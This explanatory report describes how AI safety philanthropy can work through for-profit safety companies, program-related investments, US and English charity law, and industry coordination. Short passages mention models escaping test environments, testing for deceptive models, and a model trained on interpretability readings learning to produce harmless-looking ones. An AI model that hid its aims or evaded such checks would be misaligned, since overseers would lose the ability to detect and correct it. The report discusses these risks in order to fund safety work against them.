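# For-profit companies, investment and industry coordination as tools for AI safety philanthropy

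## What can a charity do about AI risk besides making grants?

AI safety philanthropy is private giving that aims to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, such as its use to build weapons or the loss of human control over it. Campos and Schiff describe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* how the field grew up around very few donors. A small group of donors supported the first research institutes in the 2000s. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, then a new nonprofit. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began an AI programme in 2016, soon became the field's main source of money, and had given $330 million by 2023. Most of its funds still come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, partly through their foundation, Good Ventures.

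Most AI safety philanthropy has gone to nonprofits as grants, meaning gifts for a stated purpose. But donors most want to influence companies, and a charity has other ways to do that. It can help start a company, buy shares in one, or pay for efforts to get several to agree on safety.

### The size of the gap

Giving to AI safety has grown fast. Coefficient Giving gave $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to give more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The best public count for the whole field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from Manifund, a small grantmaking platform. The thirteen funders in its main table total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough, because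 several entries are guesses and some dollars are counted twice when funders on the list give to one another. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The second-largest entry, at $250 million, is the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI.

Investors bought about $81 billion of shares when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press report "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever". That is more than forty times what all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in the year. Even new AI companies raise more than the charities do. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 new AI laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years. About two thirds of them had no commercial product.

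A charity can be useful without outspending companies by paying for work they neglect. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), for example, credits the grantmaker's funding with tests of hacking ability that evaluators now run on new models before release. Having less money than the companies still makes hiring harder. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that some of the people the grantmaker tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. Companies also make a few decisions alone, such as when to release a model and how much to test it first, and a grant to a university influences those decisions only indirectly.

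The gap may narrow. According to TNW, Nan Ransohoff of the payments firm Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together hold about $370 billion for charity, or about $37 billion a year at a 10% payout. That estimate depends on share prices, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The money for scrutinizing AI companies would also come from those companies' own wealth.

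### Three other tools

Donors can found or fund companies whose products make AI safer. Coefficient has supported Theorem, a start-up that began as a research nonprofit and builds tools to prove that AI-written code is correct. The hope is that paying customers will finance more growth than any grantmaker would, and that AI developers will adopt a safety product because it is good for business.

Investing means buying shares in companies that others run, including the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. An investor might hope to give a careful company an advantage over careless ones, to be heard by its managers, or to earn money for later grants. These aims can conflict, because a shareholder who is counting on the profits has a reason not to press for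 precautions that would reduce them.

Finally, a charity can support coordination between rival companies. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier AI labs. The inspections would look for security failures before a model's release, such as a model escaping its test environment. Companies in a race may skip precautions because each expects the others to skip them. They would have less reason to do this if they could check on one another.

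Some grantmakers already make investments as well as grants. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start new organisations in AI safety and security, offers nonprofits grants of up to $3 million and also makes venture investments of up to $5 million, sometimes much more. US law treats gifts, charitable investments and ordinary investments very differently, even though a $2 million cheque to a young company can look the same in all three cases.

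### The legal forms

A *public charity* is a tax-exempt organisation that usually draws its support from many donors or from government. Donors can deduct gifts to it from their taxable income. There is no fixed percentage cap on how much of a company it may own. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which has filed its tax returns as a public charity, owns 26% of OpenAI.

A *private foundation* is also a charity, but it gets its money from one donor, one family or a few people. Congress has trusted private foundations less than other charities, and requires them to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, publish a detailed tax return and obey special restrictions.

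A *limited liability company* (LLC) is an ordinary form of private business. Its owner gets no tax deduction for putting money in, and charity law does not apply to it. Some very rich donors still use one for their giving.

A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in its charter. It pays tax like any other company. Anthropic and OpenAI both take this form. In Delaware, where many US companies register, only shareholders, not the intended beneficiaries, can sue to enforce the balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

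A *trade association* is a nonprofit that companies in one industry join to pursue common interests. The most important industry body for AI risk is the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading AI developers set up in 2023. Trade associations generally pay no income tax on their dues, but a gift to one is not a charitable gift. A private foundation can still pay a trade association for a specific charitable project, such as published safety research, if the foundation supervises how the association spends the money.

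A donor can use several legal forms at once. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists a public charity, a private foundation, donor-advised funds (accounts at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants) and a social welfare organisation, a type of nonprofit that can lobby much more freely. The staff who investigate the grants work for an LLC.

### What a US private foundation may not do

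The restrictions date from 1969 and work through penalty taxes. Several depend on who counts as a *disqualified person*, meaning an insider: a major donor, a foundation manager, a close relative of either, or a company in which such people hold more than 35% of the votes.

Section 4941 of the tax code prohibits self-dealing. With narrow exceptions, a foundation may not buy from, sell to, lend to or rent from an insider, even at a fair price. A donor who owns shares in an AI start-up cannot sell them to the foundation even at half their value. The foundation also may not use its money to benefit an insider indirectly, for example by propping up a company so that the donor's own shares keep their price. The insider owes a penalty of 10% of the amount involved for each year, and 200% if they do not undo the deal.

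The *Internal Revenue Code*, published by GovInfo, also limits a foundation's holdings in a company to 20% of the voting stock, minus whatever percentage its insiders own. If the donor has 15%, the foundation may have 5%. The ceiling rises to 35% where outsiders have effective control of the company, and a foundation may always hold up to 2% of the votes and 2% of the total value, according to the text reproduced by Missouri Southern State University. A foundation over the limit pays a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and a second tax of 200% if it still does not sell, according to the IRS, the US tax authority. Bloomberg Tax explains that Congress worried that managers would give their attention to the business instead of the charity, and that the business would serve the donor's family.

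Since 2018, one large exception has allowed a foundation to own all of a company indefinitely. Lawyers call it the Newman's Own exception, after the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. According to Cummings & Lockwood's summary for clients, *Newman's Own Exception Makes It Easier* (2018), the foundation must own 100% of the voting stock and must not have bought it, the profits must go to charity, and the donor's family must stay out of running the business. The exception therefore suits a founder who wants to give a whole company away, but it doesn't help a foundation that wants to buy a safety company or hold a controlling 51% of one.

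The third restriction is a tax on reckless investing. Under the IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)*, a foundation that puts its charitable work at risk through an investment owes 10% of the amount invested. An investment is allowed if the managers used ordinary care and prudence, considering the whole portfolio. In 2015 the IRS confirmed that managers may take the charity's mission into account and need not seek the highest return. This is the legal basis for *mission-related investments*, which foundations make from the endowment for a return but choose partly for their fit with the mission.

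### The program-related investment

The same section of the code makes room for something close to a grant. A *program-related investment* is a loan or share purchase that a foundation makes mainly to serve its charitable purpose. The IRS applies three tests:

1. The primary purpose is to accomplish one or more of the foundation's charitable purposes.
2. Producing income or a gain in value is not a significant purpose.
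3. Influencing legislation or elections is not a purpose at all.

On the second test, it matters whether investors seeking only profit would be likely to accept the same terms. If they would, that is evidence that the investment is an ordinary one, but it isn't conclusive. An investment also doesn't fail the test just because it makes a lot of money.

The Council on Foundations' *Examples of Permissible and Impermissible Program-Related Investments* reproduces the standard example, a loan at below-market interest to a small business in a run-down urban area. The business's owners belong to a disadvantaged minority and cannot borrow on affordable terms. Shares can also qualify. The law firm Caplin & Drysdale describes a ruling in which the IRS accepted a foundation's equity stake in a high-risk fund. Another law firm, Adler & Colvin, considers a qualifying investment more like a grant than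 an investment, and the usual standards of prudence do not govern it. It also counts toward the foundation's yearly payout.

Anderson and Brown (2026) write in *A grant isn't always the right tool* that fewer than 1% of foundations make a program-related investment in any given year. They attribute this to a belief that such investments require specialist lawyers, heavy paperwork and a reorganisation, which they found to be largely wrong. But they studied foundations that had recently started making these investments, so their findings are weaker evidence about foundations that looked into them and gave up.

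### A $2 million example

Suppose a private foundation has an endowment of $100 million and so must pay out about $5 million a year. It wants to invest $2 million in a company that builds tools for testing AI models. This would buy 8% of the company's voting stock, of which the foundation's donor already owns 15%.

| | Grant | Program-related investment | Endowment investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the foundation must be able to show | The money pays for charitable work, and any gain to the company's owners is incidental | The three tests | Ordinary care and prudence across the portfolio |
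| Supervision | Prior inquiry, written agreement, regular reports | The same | Whatever a prudent investor would do |
| Counts toward the $5 million payout? | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20% limit on business holdings | Does not arise | Does not apply | Applies |
| If the company fails | The foundation has spent $2 million of its payout | The same | It has lost $2 million and still owes the full payout |
| If the shares triple in value and the foundation sells | It gets nothing back | It gets $6 million, and must pay out $2 million of that again | It gets $6 million for the endowment |

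The grant is legal even though the recipient is a business. The foundation has to monitor how the money is spent, a duty that US tax law calls expenditure responsibility, and the agreement has to limit the money to charitable work. A set of tests that anyone can use would fit that requirement well, but the company's sales team would not.

"Testing for public safety" is one of the purposes that can make an organisation tax-exempt, but it is not among the purposes listed in section 170 of the tax code, which a foundation's grants and program-related investments have to serve. Lawyers for a foundation that funds model testing would therefore need to base the case on a listed purpose, most likely scientific research in the public interest.

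Whether the purchase qualifies as a program-related investment depends largely on who else is buying. If no venture capital fund will invest because the company's best customers are underfunded government institutes, the second test is easy to meet. If many funds want to buy at the same price, the foundation will find it harder to justify the investment. It can strengthen its case by asking for terms that a pure investor would not care about, such as publication of the test methods or free access for academics. The IRS does accept program-related investments alongside commercial ones on similar terms. But tax aside, strong demand from other funds should concern the foundation because the company would probably have raised the money anyway.

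The third test also matters here, because demand for testing tools might depend on a law that makes testing compulsory. The foundation may invest to get the tools built, but not to help the company campaign for that law.

The endowment route looks simplest, but it is the one where the donor's 15% stake causes trouble. The foundation's ceiling is 20% minus 15%, or 5%, and it would hold 8%. The excess is 3% of a company worth $25 million, or $750,000 of stock. The first tax would be $75,000, and if the foundation failed to sell the excess, the second would be $1.5 million. If the company's founders have no tie to the foundation and hold effective control, as founders of young companies often do, the ceiling rises to 35% minus 15%, or 20%, and the foundation can keep its 8%. All three routes still raise the question of whether the foundation's $2 million is there to help the donor's shares.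 The donor could not fix this by selling the 15% to the foundation, since that would be self-dealing.

Coefficient deals with the financial interest differently. By default, it now gives any equity from its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, so neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a stake in the companies it funds. The foundation announced this in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The stated reason is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent. The drawback is that any profit buys bed nets instead of more AI safety work.

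### The same question in England

English law relies on the general duties of trustees. It has no separate class of private foundation, no 20% ceiling and no compulsory yearly payout.

For the $2 million stake, English trustees would probably use the power of *social investment*, which Parliament added to the Charities Act 2011 in 2016. It covers an investment that a charity makes both to further its purposes directly and to get some financial return. The trustees must consider whether they need advice and be satisfied that the two benefits together make the investment worthwhile for the charity. Unlike a US foundation, which must show under the second American test that profit was not a significant purpose, an English charity can openly seek a financial return alongside its charitable aims.

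The leading case on investing endowment money is *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022). The trustees of two family charities whose purposes included protecting the environment wanted to exclude investments that did not fit the goals of the Paris climate agreement, even if this might reduce their returns. *Harries v Church Commissioners* (1992), a case about the Church of England's investments, had left doubt about how far trustees could go with such a policy, so they asked the High Court, which approved it.

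The judge reasoned that trustees must further the charity's purposes, which they normally do by seeking the best return at a suitable level of risk. If they reasonably believe that an investment may conflict with those purposes, they may exclude it, but they have to weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the conflict against those of the financial loss. They may also consider lost donations and damage to the charity's reputation. The judge warned trustees to be careful about decisions on purely moral grounds, because a charity's supporters can legitimately disagree about morals.

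On that reasoning, an English AI safety charity could either refuse to hold shares in frontier AI companies or keep them, as long as its trustees had weighed the choice honestly. The case is less helpful to trustees who want to buy such shares to gain influence, because it concerned excluding investments. Those trustees would do better to rely on the social investment power.

### Why some donors skip the charity

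An LLC avoids nearly all of the American rules above. It can own 51% of a testing company, buy shares from its own owner, invest on any terms and lobby for a testing law. It also has no minimum payout.

A founder who puts shares in an LLC instead of a private foundation gives up an immediate tax deduction, but for the founder of a young company that deduction can be small. The deduction for giving unlisted shares to a private foundation is generally limited to what the giver paid for them, which for a founder is often close to nothing. The owner of an LLC can also still claim a deduction later, when the LLC gives money or shares to a public charity.

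An LLC files nothing comparable to a private foundation's yearly return, which is public and lists each grant recipient and amount, as well as the foundation's investments, major contributors and managers' pay. Anthropic chose an LLC for the fund that will hold 5% of its shares. The company has promised to report on the fund's activities, but Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told The New Indian Express that "transparency is voluntary".

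The missing return matters more in AI safety than in most fields. If a donor uses an LLC to fund a group that tests AI models, outsiders have no filing that would show whether the LLC also owns shares in the companies that make them. Even the totals for the field depend on what funders choose to publish. To estimate them, Manifund had to draw on job advertisements, a web page that a funder had since taken down, and private messages.

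## When should an AI safety project be a company rather than a charity?

An AI safety project's legal form largely determines who will fund it. A charity can charge for its work but cannot sell shares, so most charities rely on grants. A company can raise money from investors, who expect it to earn the money back from customers. A company is the better choice when customers will pay for the same work that reduces the risk and doing much more of that work would help, but many AI safety projects have no such customers.

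### The case for companies

Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit*, by Carol N and Austin (2026), argues that founders with charitable aims often choose the nonprofit form out of habit. A company can grow much faster, because it can sell shares and reinvest its revenue. It also learns faster, because paying users react within days and know what they want, while donors usually judge a charity once every 3 to 12 months and have to guess what people in the future will need.

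A company also doesn't depend on the approval of a few grantmakers. Manifund expects AI safety funding to grow a hundredfold and doubts that the number of trusted grantmakers can keep up. A company can pay staff partly in shares, which helps when they also have offers from frontier labs.

*AI safety needs startups*, by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people who want to work on AI safety, argues that selling products can help get safety research used. A paper on how to monitor AI agents helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it, but a manager can buy a product based on the same research without sharing the inventor's worries about AI. Far more money is also available to companies than to charities. BlueDot cites an estimate of $190 billion of venture capital for AI in 2025.

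The point about scarce grants was stronger a few years ago. Ben Stewart, who works at the grantmaker Longview but was speaking personally, replied to Carol N and Austin that so much money will soon be available to charities that this may be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious one. Stewart also doubts that venture investors are much more efficient. He roughly estimates that they invest $4 million to $8 million per employee each year, while Coefficient Giving gives away about $6 million per employee. Austin answered that more money will not speed up funders' decisions. He said fundraising for Manifund's own projects had stalled for weeks or months while each funder asked why another wasn't paying.

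### What customers do to a mission

Every funder pushes an organisation toward what the funder wants. AI safety donors at least want AI to be safer, so a charity that tries to please them will do what they consider good work, whereas customers mostly want their own problem solved soon. Critics of setting up safety projects as companies conclude that founders should try for grants first and start a company only if the few relevant grantmakers turn them down.

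Someone with long experience of charity boards replied that a typical new charity achieves nothing and never finds out. Suppose a team builds a test of whether a model can act on its own for long periods. If no AI developer adopts it, the team has accomplished nothing, and a company trying to sell the test would learn this quickly. But a sale shows only that the buyer finds the test useful, not that it would catch a dangerous model. Revenue is therefore a good guide when a tool clearly makes AI safer and the doubt is whether anyone will use it, but a poor one when nobody knows if the tool works against a danger that has not yet occurred.

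A charity that goes wrong mostly wastes its grants, while a company that drifts from its safety goal can grow large doing harm, for example by helping developers build more capable models faster. BlueDot admits that many start-ups with a strong safety thesis will drift in this way or into neighbouring markets, but argues that drift is often healthy because the original plan was often bad.

Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, described this drift in detail while it was still a nonprofit. Eric Ho, in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, had proposed several business models for safety companies, and Apollo replied with two examples of what could go wrong:

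- A company sells a product to pay for its safety research. When it has to choose, it moves its best people to the product, because the company's survival depends on it.
- A company sets out to test the most capable models, since those are the most likely to be dangerous. It finds that only a few developers make them, while a great many businesses use weaker models and would pay well for tests of their own applications. It ends up with more revenue and less effect on the risk.

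Each step is easy to justify at the time. Going back is hard because by then some investors have bought into the product and some employees have joined only to build it. Apollo advised starting a company only if the business and the mission would stay compatible when things got difficult. Ho went on to run Goodfire, a safety company, and Apollo also became a company.

Stewart argues more broadly that a founder cannot put both extreme profits and extreme good first, because each takes single-minded effort. Most successful companies will therefore do well on one and be mediocre on the other, and a company that does a lot of good but makes only modest profits could probably have been a charity. That last inference is too hasty, because even a company that only breaks even leaves grant money free for other projects.

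### The tax advantage against the chance of growth

Charities have one clear financial advantage. A US donor who pays income tax at the top rate of 37% can give $100 of earnings to a charity, but has only $63 left after tax to put into a company. The charity therefore receives about 1.59 times as much (100/63).

Manifund weighs this against an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold. If the company otherwise stays at its starting size, its expected size is

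0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

This puts the company only about 20% ahead of the charity in size (1.9 ÷ 1.59), though Manifund considers it worth "way more" than the tax deduction. Being larger also doesn't necessarily mean doing more good. The two do equal good when about 84% of the company's work (1.59 ÷ 1.9) serves the mission as well as the charity's work would. If the company spends more than about a sixth of its effort on things that matter only to customers, the charity does more good.

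Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. In the calculation, nine in ten companies keep their starting size, which is optimistic for start-ups. If half of them closed, four in ten stayed the same size and one in ten grew tenfold, the expected size would be 1.4. The charity would then score higher than even a company that never drifted, unless charities closed at a similar rate. Drift is also more likely in a large company with many investors to satisfy. A company that stayed wholly on mission while small, but only half on mission once large, would score 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.5, which is also 1.4.

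Other omissions favour the company. Donors to a foundation have already taken their tax deduction, and the foundation can invest the money instead of granting it. The factor of 1.59 doesn't apply to that money, so the company comes out ahead if just 53% of its work serves the mission. Venture funding matters even more, because most of it would otherwise have gone to unrelated start-ups, whereas a grant to one safety charity usually leaves less for another. A successful founder may also give the profits away later, as Moskovitz has done.

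### Which safety work has a customer

A business can charge only for goods it can withhold from people who don't pay, which economists call excludable goods. Much of AI safety is instead a public good, which benefits everyone whether they pay or not.

| Work | Possible customer | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a business's AI agents | Businesses that use agents | The business bears the cost when an agent goes wrong |
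| Attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses | AI developers and businesses | The same |
| Tools for seeing inside models | AI developers, medical researchers | The tools also make models more useful |
| Openly published basic research | Nobody | Everyone can read it without paying |
| Public scrutiny of AI companies | The AI companies | A watchdog should not take their money |
| Campaigning for AI laws | Nobody | The benefit goes to the whole public |

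Manifund's examples of companies that sell safety services are Apollo, Goodfire and Gray Swan, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Demand for monitoring is strong. WitnessAI, whose software lets businesses monitor their AI agents, raised $58 million in early 2026 and reported that its annual recurring revenue had grown more than 500% in a year (Los Angeles Times, *WitnessAI Raises $58M*, 2026). Such software can stop an agent from leaking a customer's data, but it is much less clear whether it would stop a capable model trying to escape control. A founder at Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, calls the AI safety market "currently very small" but expects it to grow a lot.

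Buyers who do want safety have trouble recognising it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to the used-car market in George Akerlof's paper on "lemons". Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for any car, so the seller of a good one cannot recover what it cost to maintain. Investors have the same difficulty. Of 56 venture capitalists surveyed in 2026, 73% expected firms that handle AI more responsibly to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposes independent certification based on what a system does in real use.

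A philanthropist can also buy a public good. Austin proposes that large grantmakers offer prizes, or pay for good safety work after someone has done it. Start-ups would raise money from investors who hoped for a share of those payments, which would move the risk of failure from donors to investors. But somebody would still have to judge how much good each project had done, and Austin concedes that this takes teams of careful grantmakers, who are in short supply.

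### Why the market underpays for shared safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out who would spend too little on safety in a simple market. One provider sells access to a language model, and several competing businesses use it. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency suffers for it and the provider doesn't. They act in this order:

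1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Everyone looks ahead, so the way to solve the model is to start from the last step. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins sales from its rivals. Its cost for each unit it sells is

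a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where *k* is the amount of safety data the agency collects and *n* is the amount the provider collects. The number *ρ* lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data fit a travel agency less well than its own. The larger *b* is, the more accidents cost, and *β* measures how quickly extra data reduce them. The remaining cost, *a*, is what the agency would pay with a perfectly trained model.

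In the third step each agency has a target level of safety, *K*, and tops up whatever the provider has supplied:

k = K − n^ρ, or zero if the provider has already reached the target

So the provider's work replaces the agencies' own spending, but it never lowers the total. The agencies generally spend more than would maximise industry-wide profits, because part of what each one gains from being safer is sales taken from its rivals, and those gains and losses cancel across the industry.

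The provider may spend too little on safety. Its work makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it gains only through a higher fee. It spends the money before the bargaining starts, and the agencies keep part of the benefit. Suppose the agencies pay a subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power, *ρ* is one half, and the agencies still do some safety work of their own. The provider then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would all gain by paying it to do more, but each bargains alone. This shortfall can disappear if the agencies compete fiercely and the provider has a strong bargaining position.

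Tsoy's economic model implies that a founder can expect businesses to buy tools that prevent their own accidents. It also implies that the market underfunds safety work on the underlying AI model, which everyone shares, so a grant or subsidy adds most there. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful. Most victims of a catastrophe would be neither the provider nor its customers, so the market would probably underpay for preventing one by even more.

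What AI companies chose to study fits this picture fairly well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways to train models on human feedback, which companies have a commercial reason to study because it also makes chatbots more helpful. Another 24% were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only one paper was about deliberately building small models that misbehave, so that researchers can test safety methods on them. Two were about systems that are safe by design, and none were about the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected companies' incentives to stay weak in these three areas and suggested that progress might need outside funding.

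The review also found no papers on controlling AI systems that their developers cannot trust. But counting papers misses unpublished research, and the field has changed since 2024. Apollo now has a product team working on monitoring and control for coding agents, so charities do not always need to fill gaps in company research.

### What happened to projects that became companies

Elicit, an AI tool that finds and summarises scientific papers, began inside a nonprofit called Ought. In September 2023 Ought announced that it had sold the technology to a new public benefit corporation, which most of its staff had joined (Ought, 2023). A board with no stake in the new company approved the sale, with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Ought kept shares in Elicit and may resume its own work if they pay off. Ought said it made the sale so that Elicit could raise money and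 grow, and Elicit had already raised $9 million. According to Elicit, more than 200,000 researchers were using the tool each month. Elicit had found most of those users while it was part of a nonprofit, so it needed to become a company more to raise money for growth than to reach users.

Apollo also changed from a nonprofit to a company on 20 January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its tests was growing quickly, that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it, and that frontier AI safety would become a large market. The company bought its technology from the nonprofit that had housed it, at a price an outside firm had assessed. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, and investors offered more money than Apollo wanted. A separate team builds the monitoring product, and donations still pay for some of the research.

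Apollo took precautions against the drift it had described. It reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. But mission directors hold one of three votes now and would hold two of six on a larger board, so they cannot win a vote alone. Apollo also plans to start with frontier companies and then adapt its tools for a broader market, which is close to the path it had warned about. Its frontier work has continued so far. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, published by Apollo Research in November 2026, describes a four-month pilot in which six evaluators worked across OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models.

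Sometimes a project's legal form depends on who offers help first. Luthien, a small organisation building products for AI coding agents, became a company in 2026 partly because Seldon Lab, a start-up programme it had joined, accepts only for-profits. Grant funding also moved more slowly than its market, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide on its tax status. Luthien's charter provides for a director chosen by an outside guardian of the mission, but the founders have postponed the appointment with no deadline. For now, the mission's main protection is that the founders' shares carry seven times the usual votes.

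Few AI safety charities could raise as much money in eighteen months as Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire was already a public benefit corporation when it raised its first $7 million in August 2024, according to its announcement. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, according to Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported a third round, of $150 million, in February 2026 that valued the company at $1.25 billion.

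Goodfire also shows how a safety tool can change when it becomes a product. An interpretability tool might reveal that a model is hiding its aims. But if a developer trains the model on the tool's readings, the model may learn to produce harmless-looking readings, and researchers lose an independent check. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes using interpretability in training to halve a language model's false statements, and the company is putting more effort into such training. In the discussion of *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, which defends this research, one critic objected to Goodfire selling the method to frontier companies, if it planned to, and another participant doubted that it did. Goodfire believes these tools will give developers more precise control over what models learn.

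Goodfire still publishes some of its research for free. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a public essay from October 2026 in which Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that single neurons in a network are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Goodfire's investors are in effect funding a public good, though the company has no obligation to keep providing it.

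Larger firms have bought some AI security start-ups. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. A sale like this pays the investors and makes the product available to many more customers. It also gives control of the research to a company with no particular duty to reduce AI risk.

### Investors who specialise in safety companies

A few investors seek out such companies. According to its listing, the *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* offers start-ups $100,000 and weekly advice from Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator. The fund invests through a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, which means it pays now and receives shares when the company next sells some at a set price. The valuation at which the money converts into shares is capped at $10 million. If the next investors value the company at $40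 million, the fund still gets shares as if it were worth $10 million, which gives it about 1% of the company, worth roughly $400,000.

Juniper Ventures invested in Apollo and in both Goodfire's first round and its $150 million round. Halcyon Futures makes grants as well as venture investments. Mozilla Ventures, which the makers of Firefox launched in 2022 with $35 million, has a wider focus that includes privacy. Other backers run training programmes for founders. The *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, lists Seldon Lab's 12-week course in San Francisco and a course of similar length by Fifty Years (50Y).

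Juniper's first Goodfire investment is the clearest financial success so far, though the gain exists only on paper until Juniper sells. A high valuation is evidence that other investors expect profits, but little evidence about whether AI has become safer. Money from specialist investors may not even make a company bigger. Apollo turned investors away, so it could probably have raised the same sum without Juniper and the Safe AI Fund. In that case, the benefit is that more of the shares belong to investors who care about the mission and are less likely to push the company away from it.

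### Insurance and regulation as sources of demand

Insurance can give businesses a financial reason to buy AI safety tools. Suppose a business has a 2% chance each year of losing $5 million to a serious mistake by its AI agent. An insurer covering that loss would expect to pay out an average of $100,000 a year. If a monitoring tool halves the chance, the insurer can cut the premium by up to $50,000, and the business has a reason to buy any tool that costs less than the cut. The insurer first has to measure the risk, which creates a market for companies that can help. BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories* (2025) features Exona Labs, a start-up founded by two former Bank of America analysts to help insurers price AI risks.

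Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to estimate and small enough to cover. A catastrophe could cost far more than any insurer owns. The premium would reflect only what the insurer could pay, and the insured company would have little financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount.

Governments can create demand more directly by making companies buy oversight. Hadfield and Clark first proposed such a scheme in 2019 and set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). The government sets a required result, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that result, and every bank must hire one. The regulators compete with one another, and the government audits them against the required result.

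Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures are too slow to write technical rules for AI, and that leaving the rules to industry takes choices about values away from elected governments. Under their scheme, the government would keep those choices, and private regulators would have a commercial reason to invent better tests. A company that makes testing tools would no longer have to persuade each customer that safety is worth paying for.

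Companies might hire the most lenient regulator they can find. The government's audits are supposed to prevent this, and they are easiest where it can count failures, such as fraudulent transactions. But it cannot compare regulators by how many AI catastrophes each has prevented, so a careless regulator may look as good as a careful one until a catastrophe happens. Clark also works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

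Tsoy's model gives some support to compulsory safety standards. In the model, a minimum level of safety never reduces total safety spending, although a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market. But until a law sets such standards, an organisation that tests for catastrophic risks has few customers apart from the AI developers themselves. A charity could pay for the tests at first, and companies could sell them once the law had created other buyers.

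## Does investing in a company change what it does?

A company can do a lot of good without any single investor having added to it. Apollo is probably an example, since it was offered more money than it wanted. In *When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?*, Brest and Born (2013) distinguish the good a company does (enterprise impact) from the part that would not have happened without a particular investor's money (that investor's *additionality*). A donor who buys shares to make AI safer needs a useful company and a reason to think it would have done less good without the purchase.

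### Money that a company could not get elsewhere

Buying listed shares almost never gives the company any money. Someone who buys stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, on an exchange pays the previous owner. The purchase could still help indirectly by raising the share price, which would let the company raise more from each new share it sells. Brest, Gilson and Wolfson (2018), in *How Investors Can (and Can't) Create Social Value*, argue that this hardly ever works. If ethical buyers push a share above the price that its expected profits justify, investors who care only about money will sell shares they own or have borrowed until the price comes back down.

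A listed company could in principle fund a good cause by selling new shares above the market price. Brest and colleagues imagine an electricity company whose shares trade at $100. It sells new ones at $120 and promises to use the money to convert its coal plants to gas. The buyers know the shares will trade at $100 afterwards, so they are in effect giving the company $20 a share. Brest and colleagues could not recall a listed company ever trying this.

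An investor can more easily change what an unlisted company does. Fewer people know much about unlisted companies, their shares rarely change hands, and nobody can bet against an overpriced one. An investor who accepts a lower return than others would demand can therefore leave the company with more money. The Gates Foundation has invested in small biotech companies on such terms to get them to work on neglected diseases.

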